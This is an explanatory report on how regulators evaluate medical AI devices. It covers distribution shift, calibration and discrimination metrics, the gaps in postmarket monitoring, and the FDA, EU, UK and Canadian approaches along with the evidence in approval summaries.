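# Robustness and performance decline of medical AI as open questions in regulatory science

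## What is tested before approval and what can change afterwards

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in patient data, such as a scan, a heart tracing or a set of laboratory results, and returns something a clinician can act on, like an outline around a suspected tumour or a probability of dying within 30 days. It relies on a model, a mathematical function whose parameters the developers fitted to past cases. In the United States, as in many other countries, a company generally needs a regulator's authorisation before it can sell such software as a medical device. The regulator bases its decision on evidence from particular patients, machines and years, but hospitals then use the device on other patients, in later years and often with other machines.

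Whether the evidence still holds after that move is a problem for regulatory science. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term for research into the tools, standards and methods that regulators need to judge whether a product is safe and works. Regulatory scientists study what a test should measure, whom it should include, and how well a product must perform to pass. Regulators say that some of these tests do not yet exist for medical AI.

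### How a device reaches the US market

US law treats software as a medical device when its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Scheduling tools, wellness apps and electronic records fall outside the definition, as does some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis of the advice (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). The maker must state the device's intended use, meaning its general purpose, and its indications for use, which *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025) describes as the specific conditions, patients and settings. For example, a program's intended use might be to flag possible bleeding on head scans, and its indicated population might be adults in emergency departments. These statements define the population in which the device has to work.

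The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most AI devices carry moderate risk and take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called its predicate. The predicate does not have to contain AI. A low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate goes through De Novo classification, and later devices of the same type can then use it as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

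FDA authorises almost all AI-enabled medical devices through the 510(k) route. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on FDA's public list up to June 2026, of which 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were PMAs. About three-quarters were for radiology. New versions of a product can appear as separate entries, and Alshahrani put the number of distinct devices at 1,195. Of the 40 De Novo grants, 22 created device types under which FDA later issued 181 clearances. The 510(k) route is also the quickest. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers 952 devices, reports median review times of 134 days for 510(k), 264 for De Novo and 349 for PMA.

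Makers usually show accuracy with a retrospective test on a fixed data set. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes how the agency would like them to run one. The guidance is non-binding and not yet final, though Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has made finalising it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

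The maker collects archived cases and keeps them away from the developers. In general, these should come from hospitals that supplied none of the development data (external validation), and FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. Each case needs a label giving the confirmed answer from the best available reference standard, such as a biopsy or a panel of specialists. The maker writes down the success criteria and the analysis plan before looking at any results, then runs the device on the cases and compares the result, with its margin of error, to the performance goal. If the device is meant to help clinicians read images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, which compares how clinicians perform with and without it.

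Suppose the model finds 180 of 200 cancers, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. The device would meet a goal of 80% but not one of 88%, because the lower bound of the interval must exceed the goal. Small design choices can inflate the measured accuracy. FDA gives the example of two phone apps for skin disease that share one diagnostic model but differ in how readily they reject a photograph as low quality. The app that rejects more will probably look more accurate, because some of the photographs it rejects are clear pictures of difficult cases.

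The confidence interval accounts for chance variation between those 200 cancers and another 200 from the same pool, but not for differences between that pool and others.

A fixed model returns the same output for the same input until the maker ships a new version, while an updated model changes in occasional releases or continuously as new data come in. The Congressional Research Service notes that under US device rules, a product is evaluated at one point in time and expected to stay largely the same. A maker who alters an authorised device generally has to file again, unless the change falls under a predetermined change control plan, which is an update plan authorised with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Performance can still change when the model is fixed, because it depends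 just as much on the patients and the data, which nobody can hold constant.

### What can shift in the data

Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the patient has the condition and Y = 0 if not. The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs among the patients assessed. A test set is a sample from one such distribution. Distribution shift means that the distribution in use is a different one, and *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) explains the drop in performance that often follows deployment in just these terms. The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

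P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and P(X | Y) is the distribution of the inputs in patients with and without the condition. In the standard types of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same product stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the distribution of outcomes given those inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives an example from heart disease. A specialist hospital sees more high-risk patients than a general practitioner, but one may hope that two people with the same risk factors face the same risk in either setting.

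In prevalence shift, a disease becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but patients with and without the disease look the same in the data as before, so P(X | Y) does not. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) uses the textbook example of an outbreak, where developers build a model when the disease is rare and hospitals apply it when the disease is common.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input now implies a different probability of the outcome. For example, if a new treatment halves deaths among patients with a given set of admission results, a model fitted to the old death rate will overstate their risk. Updated clinical guidelines can also cause concept drift, even when patients' underlying condition is unchanged, by leading doctors to diagnose the same findings differently.

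The types overlap more than the definitions suggest. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient with inputs X has the condition are

P(Y=1 | X) / P(Y=0 | X) = [P(X | Y=1) / P(X | Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

and so a prevalence shift changes P(Y | X) as well. It does so in an orderly way, multiplying every patient's odds by the same number, and a statistician who knows the new prevalence can correct for it. Concept drift, in the sense that worries people, follows no such rule.

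Changes in equipment are harder to classify. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for characterising shifts, lists new laboratory testing protocols under covariate shift. That is correct as long as a given reading keeps its meaning. If a new analyser reads 10% higher on the same blood, the people with results just above the old cut-off now include some who would previously have fallen below it, so P(Y | X) has changed even though the patients have not. In imaging, FDA warns that developers can end up with a model tuned to features of particular scanners or sites, and mentions the ruler that sometimes appears in photographs of melanoma. If the ruler appears in all the cancer pictures and none of the others, it predicts cancer perfectly in that archive but gives no information in a clinic that photographs every mole with one.

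Changes in record-keeping can worsen a model's performance even when nothing medical has changed. FDA wants makers to monitor for data problems such as missing values, duplicate records and mismatched data types. For example, after a hospital replaces its records system, a blank that used to mean "not tested" might reach the model as a zero.

Real events seldom cause only one type of shift. A pandemic may change who comes to hospital, how many of them have the disease and how doctors treat it, in the same month. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) points out that when P(X) and P(Y | X) change together, a remedy designed for only one of those changes will not be enough.

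### Measuring performance

Most models produce a score or a probability, and a threshold turns it into a yes or a no. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. When the model flags a patient, the doctor mostly wants to know the PPV.

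As an example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 patients in a clinic where 10% have the condition, then on 1,000 in a clinic where 2% do.

| | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged (90%) | 90 | 18 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| Wrongly flagged (10%) | 90 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 90/180 = 50% | 18/116 ≈ 15.5% |

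Nobody has touched the model. In the first clinic half of the alarms are genuine, and in the second more than five in six are false. In general, with prevalence π,

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

The example assumes that the clinics differ only in prevalence. If the sick patients in the second clinic also have milder disease, which seems likely in a screening programme, sensitivity will probably fall too.

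Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. It measures only how well the model ranks patients, which is called discrimination. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this limitation with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUC was 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing every predicted probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the model would then advise against extensive surgery for a woman who almost certainly has cancer.

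Calibration catches that error. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10% turn out to have the condition. The usual summary comes from fitting one more small regression, here in the form that *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) uses:

logit P(Y=1) = α + β · logit(p̂), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

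and p̂ is the model's prediction. The ideal is a calibration intercept α of 0 and a calibration slope β of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, for instance, patients with a predicted risk of 90% really have a risk of 75%, and those with a predicted 10% really have 25%. A negative intercept means that predictions are too high on average, a positive one that they are too low. That reading is cleanest when the analyst holds the slope at 1 while estimating the intercept, as *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) does. If both float, the two errors mix.

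The two clinics show how a prevalence shift affects calibration. The pre-test odds of the condition are 1 to 9 in the first clinic and 1 to 49 in the second, so by the formula above every patient's odds are multiplied by 9/49. If a model is well calibrated in the first clinic, a patient it puts at 50% risk in the second has a true risk of 15.5%. The calibration slope stays at 1, and the intercept drops from 0 to ln(9/49), about −1.69. The shift also changes the trade-off that a treatment threshold represents. A doctor who treats everyone above a predicted 10% implicitly accepts, at the margin, nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. In the second clinic, the same threshold corresponds to a true risk of 2%, or 49 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on software that looks for early cancerous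 change in the oesophagus, draws on earlier work to identify recalibration, the decision rule and performance assessment as the steps where prevalence shift most needs attention.

The AUC, meanwhile, does not change. van Amsterdam generalizes this result. Discrimination depends on P(X | Y), so it survives a prevalence shift. Calibration depends on P(Y | X), so it survives a covariate shift, at least if the model was perfectly calibrated at first. Diagnosis usually means inferring a cause from its effects, and a new mix of patients then tends to bring a new prevalence, so calibration should worsen while the AUC holds. Prognosis predicts future effects from present causes, so the AUC should change while calibration holds. van Amsterdam checked this against 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models and found that discrimination did vary more for the prognostic ones. However, only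 16 of those validations concerned diagnostic models, so the comparison is weak evidence. Even so, a drop in one of these measures at a new hospital may be the expected result of a change in patients, and a regulator who looks only at the AUC could miss a serious loss of calibration.

### Robustness and reliability

In ordinary speech the two words are nearly interchangeable. Here robustness means how well performance holds up across a stated range of changed conditions, and reliability means consistently adequate performance in ordinary use over time. Some notation makes the difference plain. Let M(f, Q) be the performance of model f on patients from distribution Q, by whichever measure one prefers, and let m be the lowest acceptable level. The model is robust over a set of conditions S if

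M(f, Q) ≥ m for every Q in S

and it is reliable if

M(f, P_t) ≥ m at every time t

where P_t is whatever mix of patients, machines and habits the hospital happens to have at time t.

Robustness would ensure reliability if P_t always stayed within S, but nobody can guarantee that. The tester has to choose S in advance, and might include three makes of scanner, a range of ages and some added image noise. If the hospital adopts a new treatment two years later and S did not cover changes in treatment, the earlier result gives no evidence of how the model will perform afterwards. Reliability does not establish robustness either. A model that has performed steadily for three years at one hospital may have met the same scanner and much the same patients throughout, so its record may cover little more than a single point of S. Van Amsterdam makes a similar point about comparisons between sites.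 If discrimination and calibration both stay the same, the most likely explanation is that the sites hardly differed, so a change in one measure but not the other is better evidence of robustness.

A regulator wants to establish that a device will withstand foreseeable change and that, once in use, it still performs as authorised. Evidence for the first claim has to exist before authorisation, and in the draft guidance FDA recommends that manufacturers assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. Only evidence from after the sale can establish the second. FDA accepts that performance may degrade in use and that testing beforehand may not control the whole risk. It wants manufacturers to monitor their devices, and the law already requires them to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. But FDA generally does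 not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) submission, the route behind 96% of authorisations so far, unless the rules for that type of device call for one.

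## What regulators say they do not yet know how to judge

Regulators have acknowledged in writing much of what they cannot yet do. An agency with an accepted method for monitoring medical AI would presumably recommend it, so a public request for ideas is fairly good evidence that no accepted method exists. This evidence is biased, since research offices also list gaps to justify their budgets. But different parts of the FDA have described much the same gap, and the rules in Europe and Canada do not resolve it either.

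### The FDA's list of missing methods

The FDA's Center for Devices and Radiological Health runs its own laboratories, and one of their 20 research programmes studies AI. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence Program* lists six gaps that drive the work. Scientists lack:

- methods for training and testing algorithms when labelled data are scarce
- methods for understanding, measuring and minimising bias
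- metrics for estimating performance, for reference standards and for uncertainty
- methods for evaluating algorithms that learn continuously
- methods for evaluating new clinical uses of AI
- methods for monitoring devices once they are on the market

"Lack of methods" seems to mean that FDA has no method whose error rates on medical AI are understood well enough for a reviewer to accept it from one company and expect it of the next. General methods for tracking a number over time already exist, and factories have used one of them, the statistical control chart, for about a century.

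The item on metrics and reference standards can matter more than all the others, because errors in the reference standard can make an accurate model look poor. Suppose that in the clinic with 1,000 patients, 10% prevalence and a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity, the reference standard gives the wrong answer for a random 5% of patients. It correctly labels 95 of the 100 sick patients as sick, but also mislabels 45 of the 900 healthy ones, so 140 patients are labelled sick. The model flags 90% of the 95 and 10% of the 45, which comes to 90 patients. Its measured sensitivity is 90/140, or 64%, while its true sensitivity is still 90%. At 2% prevalence, the same labelling error would lower measured sensitivity to 32%. A hospital that replaced biopsies with a slightly less reliable panel of readers could see a drop like this and wrongly conclude that the model had failed. FDA mentions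 both low prevalence and the difficulty of obtaining true answers as reasons evaluation is hard.

Continuously learning systems pose a different problem because a premarket test covers only one version. If a system updates itself every week, after a year the hospital is using a version about 50 updates later than the one FDA reviewed.

FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes three of the agency's research projects on monitoring. One concerns out-of-distribution inputs, which are cases unlike any in the data used to develop the model, such as a child's scan sent to a model trained on adults. Another tracks data drift and model performance. The third uses federated evaluation, which generally means that each hospital tests the model on its own patients and shares only the results, not patient records. FDA wants the tools to detect changes in a device's inputs,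 monitor its outputs and explain why performance varies. A tool that does one of these jobs may not help with the others. For example, detecting that scans look different does not show whether the model's answers got worse, and measuring a fall in accuracy does not show whether the scanner or the patients caused it.

Researchers outside the FDA see the same gap. The University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the university's scientists are working with the FDA on ways to assess the reliability of AI devices before and after deployment. ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, set up the PRECISE-AI funding programme when the FDA had authorised just over 950 AI devices. The programme's premise, according to Healthcare IT News' *HHS to fund AI-enabled medical device maintenance tools*, was that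 models may degrade as patients, equipment and IT systems change, and that users struggle to monitor and maintain them with current techniques.

### What the draft guidance asks of a monitoring plan

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is the closest thing it has to a specification for monitoring. The guidance suggests that a plan describe how the maker will collect and analyse data to detect changes in performance and assess their effect on safety. The maker should also watch for likely causes, including changes in demographics or disease prevalence, shifts or corruption in the input data, and changes in who uses the device and how. The plan may also cover software processes for monitoring the device where it runs, a way to release fixes promptly, and a procedure for telling users what the monitoring found.

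FDA's draft does not specify which measure makers must use, how many cases they must check, how often they must check them, or how large a decline should trigger action. FDA asks only that makers respond "in a timely fashion". One maker could compare the device's output with biopsy results for 50 cancers a year and act if sensitivity fell by ten points. Another could check thousands of cases every month and act on a two-point fall. Both plans would fit FDA's description, but the first would be close to useless. If the model found 45 of the 50 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 79% to 96%, so even a ten-point fall would be hard to tell from chance.

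The advice on robustness is also open-ended, because the maker mostly decides which changes count as reasonably foreseeable and how far performance may fall under them. In the earlier notation, the maker proposes both the set of conditions S and the minimum performance m.

The guidance is not binding, so whether a maker must have a monitoring plan depends on the device's route to market. For a PMA device, FDA can make monitoring a condition of approval. For a De Novo device, FDA can require monitoring through special controls, which are binding rules that also apply to later devices of the same type. Otherwise, a 510(k) submission usually needs no plan, though FDA recommends including one if the maker relies on monitoring to control a risk.

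The draft was still not final in October 2026, 21 months after publication. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the B-list, for documents the agency will publish if resources permit. It is now on the list of top priorities for the year to September 2027, but this does not guarantee completion. Taylor reported that one of the seven final documents on that list was carried over from the year before.

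### The request for comment

On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). In the background section of its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency writes that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly through retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The same kinds of tests usually support an authorisation. The FDA thinks they may still help establish a baseline, though they aren't meant to show how well a device will work in a hospital two years later.

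The questions fall into six groups:

- **Performance measures.** Which indicators of safety, effectiveness and reliability do people use, how do they define and weight them, and over what period?
- **Methods and infrastructure.** Which tools do they use to monitor devices, and how do they divide the work between human experts and automated checks?
- **Data.** Do they rely on health records, device logs or patients' own reports, and what do they do about missing or incompatible data?
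- **Triggers and responses.** What prompts a closer look, and how do they define a decline in performance and respond to it?
- **Users.** How do clinicians' habits affect performance over time, and which designs or training keep use safe as systems change?
- **Everything else.** What obstacles did they meet, what incentives helped, and how did they protect privacy?

Some of these questions are very basic, such as what counts as a decline and how long a period "real-world clinical use" refers to. A regulator with a settled approach would not need to ask them. FDA also treats data drift, concept drift and model drift as names for the same thing, although a change in the mix of patients and a change in what a given scan implies need different remedies.

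The agency said it was most interested in methods already used at scale in clinical settings and supported by real-world evidence. That greatly narrows the range of methods, since it favours working systems over statistical proposals. The document states that it proposes no policy, so it is better evidence of what the agency wanted to learn than of what it intends to require.

### Who should do the monitoring

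More than 100 comments came in, and Healthcare Dive reported that the main groups disagreed about who should do the work and whether the FDA needs new rules at all.

AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposed a universal duty. It argued that the existing quality-system rules already contain "robust mechanisms" for validating designs and monitoring devices after sale, and that duplicate or prescriptive requirements could harm safety and innovation. It wanted the FDA to match monitoring to risk and to build on international standards, because no single approach suits every device. Olympus and Masimo, two manufacturers, took similar positions.

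The FDA has some reason to wait until it can recommend a method before ordering everyone to monitor performance. A program that measures the volume of a heart chamber and one that predicts sepsis need different labels, sample sizes and alarms. If the FDA ordered monitoring sooner, it might collect a lot of figures that nobody could compare, and false alarms could lead hospitals to switch off devices that still worked.

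The weaker part of AdvaMed's case is its reliance on existing rules. Those rules do require makers to manage the risk of undesirable changes in performance. But FDA generally does not check compliance with the quality-system rules when it reviews a 510(k) submission, so a reviewer may clear a device without seeing how its maker will monitor it. The duty to report injuries and malfunctions also depends on somebody noticing a problem. In its draft guidance, FDA says users may well not notice problems in a highly automated process with little human involvement, or in prognosis, where the clinician who sees the prediction may not be the one who later sees the patient's outcome.

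The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, another trade group, argued that locked models, which do not change on their own, may carry less risk and need no postmarket monitoring, Healthcare Dive reported. The group would reserve special mechanisms for models that update themselves. That argument is hard to reconcile with the earlier two-clinic example, where most alarms became false even though the model never changed. A locked model avoids the risk of a bad update, but it cannot adapt when its patients change.

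The American Hospital Association (AHA), which says it represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other care organisations (AHA, 2025), wanted manufacturers to monitor medical AI, with requirements ranging from periodic revalidation to continuous surveillance depending on risk. It wanted these requirements to focus on AI that diagnoses or treats disease and to exclude administrative tools and clinical decision support. It argued that hospitals can struggle to find flaws in opaque models, and that some, especially small rural ones, lack the staff to try. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, rather than clinicians, to be responsible.

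Manufacturers and hospitals each have an interest in giving the work to the other, but dividing it is also difficult in practice. The manufacturer knows the model and can compare customers, while the hospital usually holds the biopsy results, later scans and death records. Neither can calculate sensitivity alone, so a rule that made manufacturers solely responsible would also have to give them access to those records.

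Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that patients experience a device's errors as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care changed, none of which an AUC measures. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who lives with a chronic illness, wanted makers to disclose when they update a model and to test it across diverse populations.

*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), published in the same month as the FDA's request, proposed that the FDA add AI-specific surveillance only where a device's output is unpredictable and an error could do meaningful harm. The FDA would rely on general safety processes for other devices. This would save effort, and it fits what both AdvaMed and the AHA say about risk. But it is difficult to decide which devices need the added surveillance, because a fixed model's output is predictable in a narrow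 sense, yet its accuracy can still fall when the patients change. A regulator who relied on that narrow sense would exempt some of the devices that most need surveillance.

### Generative AI

Generative models, which produce text or images instead of a score, are harder to monitor. A drafted radiology report can describe a tumour correctly but omit a fracture and mention a previous scan that never took place, so it can't be marked simply right or wrong like a yes-or-no answer. The same input can also produce different wording on different days. A device maker may also build on another company's general-purpose model, which that company may change.

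On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, and its announcement invited views on risk assessment, premarket evaluation and postmarket monitoring, among other topics (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) points out that these devices range from tools that give patients information to systems that can initiate clinical orders. The discussion paper proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. These criteria might help the FDA decide which devices to watch most closely, but they do not provide a way to measure whether a device's performance has declined.

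More than 500 comments followed, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. They came from patients, healthcare providers and device firms (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The disagreement over responsibility continued from the year before. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes provider groups lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth, also asked for manufacturer accountability, along with predetermined change control plans and federal-state sandboxes for supervised trials (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The Chamber supported the two-axis idea,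 with refinements, but warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

The FDA is also paying for research on how to score generated text. It gave Cognita Imaging a $1.29 million contract to develop a "jury" of large language models that would evaluate AI-written radiology reports across a million examinations, according to Pennic (2026), in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*. Such a jury could score far more reports than radiologists have time to read. It would also need to be checked, because a change to one of its models can shift the scores even when the device stays the same. Taylor reported that the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027 include drafting guidance on generative AI.

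### Europe, Britain and Canada

Other regulators impose firmer duties to monitor, but they also leave the method largely to the manufacturer.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires every manufacturer, including makers of AI devices, to run a postmarket surveillance system and gather data on quality, performance and safety throughout a device's life. The manufacturer's plan must contain "suitable indicators and threshold values" for reassessing benefit and risk. Unlike FDA's draft, European law therefore requires a threshold, but the manufacturer proposes its value. The manufacturer must also report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of certain lesser incidents, but it likewise specifies in its plan how it will test for significance.

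The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes medical AI if an outside body must assess the device before sale. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Manufacturers must state the accuracy level and how it was measured in the instructions for use. The article does not define "appropriate". It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in effect conceding that the law was passed before the means of judging compliance were ready. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data actively and systematically, and makers of medical devices may include this in the surveillance system they already run.

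These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as AI for recruitment, were postponed to 2 December 2027. One of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late.

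Great Britain strengthened its general rules for medical devices in June 2025. Manufacturers must now have a postmarket surveillance plan, report serious incidents sooner and look for trends. The rules cover all kinds of devices and set no performance limit specific to AI. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been testing possible methods in its AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials work through unsolved regulatory problems on real products. The pilot included a service that monitors AI tools across several hospitals for drift.

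Health Canada's February 2025 guidance on machine learning devices asks manufacturers to describe, before they receive a licence, how they will monitor performance after sale and control the risks. Canadian law separately requires them to report incidents and to prepare regular summaries of what they have learned about a device's safety and effectiveness. As in Britain, the manufacturer chooses which measure to track and what level triggers an alarm.

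In 2021 the FDA, MHRA and Health Canada jointly published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The last is that makers should monitor deployed models and manage the risks of retraining them. Five years later, none of the three regulators has specified how much of a fall in performance is unacceptable.

### The ECRI contract

The FDA's most concrete recent step is a contract with ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on healthcare safety, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026. It had also replied to the 2025 request for comment, according to its *AI resources*.

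ECRI will form an advisory group of US hospitals, analyse 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish evaluation reports and interactive dashboards, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). Hospital recruitment runs through March 2027, so if the 12 months begin only after that, the full data will not exist before spring 2028. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had already mentioned the FDA contract at a conference in November and said the hospitals would help build the evaluation framework. He gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). The work is separate from ECRI's network for reporting AI incidents, which relies on people noticing that something went wrong.

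If ECRI collects the same measure for the same device at many hospitals, it could detect declines in performance that individual hospitals mostly cannot. Suppose each hospital sees 200 cancers a year, and a model's sensitivity drops from 90% in the first half of the year to 85% in the second. With 100 cancers in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 4.7 percentage points, so one hospital could not distinguish the five-point fall from chance. Pooling data from 20 such hospitals would reduce the standard error to about one point, making the fall clearly distinguishable from chance.

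Pooling helps detect only declines that the hospitals share. If sensitivity fell by five points at one of the 20 hospitals, perhaps after it bought a new scanner, the pooled figure would move by a quarter of a point, too little for anyone to notice. ECRI would have to look at each hospital separately, where the numbers are small again. The calculation also assumes that the hospitals supply confirmed diagnoses for all those patients, including the ones the model did not flag. If they confirm only the flagged cases, the missed cancers are not counted and nobody can calculate sensitivity.

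A year is also short. It could be long enough to show the effect of a new records system or a bad software update, but probably not of a slow change in treatment or in the local population. Participation will also be voluntary. The AHA warned that small rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI at all. Such hospitals seem unlikely to join, so the dashboards may describe hospitals that were already paying attention to how their AI performs.

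## What approval files, incident reports and hospital surveys show

The ECRI contract will probably not yield a full year of data before 2028, so for now any overview of medical AI has to rely on records kept for other purposes. The FDA publishes a summary of most devices it authorises, a list of recalls and a database of incident reports, and researchers have asked hospitals what they do after installing a model. These sources show what makers say they tested, what people reported and who, if anyone, checks the models. They contain very few measurements of how accurately a device works in use, so they can't show whether its performance has declined.

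### What the authorisation summaries contain

The maker of a 510(k) device usually writes its public summary. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's public files on 903 AI devices listed by August 2024. They found a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%) and an explicit statement that there had been none for 218 (24%). They found no information in the files for the other 180 on whether there had been a study.

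Of the 505 studies, 41 were prospective and 12 were randomised trials. In a prospective study, researchers fix the protocol before enrolling patients as they arrive, so they test the device on the blurred images and incomplete records that a curated archive may leave out. These 53 studies cover 6% of all the devices. The true share could be higher, because about half of the 505 studies had no stated design.

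Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, got a similar result from 691 devices authorised by July 2023. They found prospective data for 8% of them. Only 127 summaries (18%) gave the number of test sites, and the median was four. At least three-quarters of those 127 tests used two or more sites, so multi-site testing is on record for at least 14% of all the devices. People outside the companies and the FDA can say little about the rest.

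Even a test at four sites may reveal little about differences between them. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 patients. If 80 of the 300 had the condition, 20 at each site, and the device detected 18 of the 20 at one site, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity there would run from about 70% to 97%. Such a test would probably not show that a device did much worse at one hospital than at the others.

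Lin and colleagues found that 31 summaries (4.5%) described the patients' demographics, and 60 (8.7%) gave results separately for groups such as men and women. Windecker and colleagues, who looked only at devices with a clinical study, found information on sex subgroups for 29% and on age subgroups for 23%. An earlier review of 692 devices, which *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* summarises, found that 3.6% of the files reported race or ethnicity. Subgroup reporting has improved in Lin's data, from 2.5% of devices before 2021 to 19% of later ones.

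Without these details, a hospital can't tell whether a device was tested on patients like its own. But the public summary is only an extract from the maker's submission, and an FDA reviewer may have seen a full breakdown by age and scanner that never reached the website. A review of summaries therefore measures disclosure more directly than it measures testing.

Published research fills little of this gap. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) found that only 77 of 545 validation studies of radiology products (14%) gave both the number of patients in a subgroup and the results for that subgroup. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found that Japan's public documents gave no product's results by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital. For three products (15%), they did give results by scanner manufacturer,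 which a hospital would want to see before buying. One lung nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across manufacturers.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) give the newest and most pessimistic count in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. They searched for registered clinical trials of every AI device authorised by 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices (2.5%), of which 12 had led to a peer-reviewed paper and three had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three trials.

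Those figures depend heavily on the search method. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials by following links in the FDA's own summary pages, so they would have missed any trial that the maker did not link. Lin and colleagues searched the medical literature for product and company names, and found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 39% of their devices. Many of those papers are presumably accuracy studies on archived scans. Very few devices have a visible trial with patient outcomes, but some of the others have been studied in other ways.

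The summaries are also hard to read consistently. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (2026) describes a language model that extracts study details from them. On 130 devices already classified by hand, the model's answers matched the manual classifications 97% of the time on whether a study was prospective, but only 82% of the time on the number of sites. In a second sample, two human readers agreed 91% of the time. Differences of a few percentage points between reviews therefore deserve little attention. The general picture has changed little since an older analysis, cited by Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues (2026) in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, found that most authorisations rested on retrospective studies at a single site.

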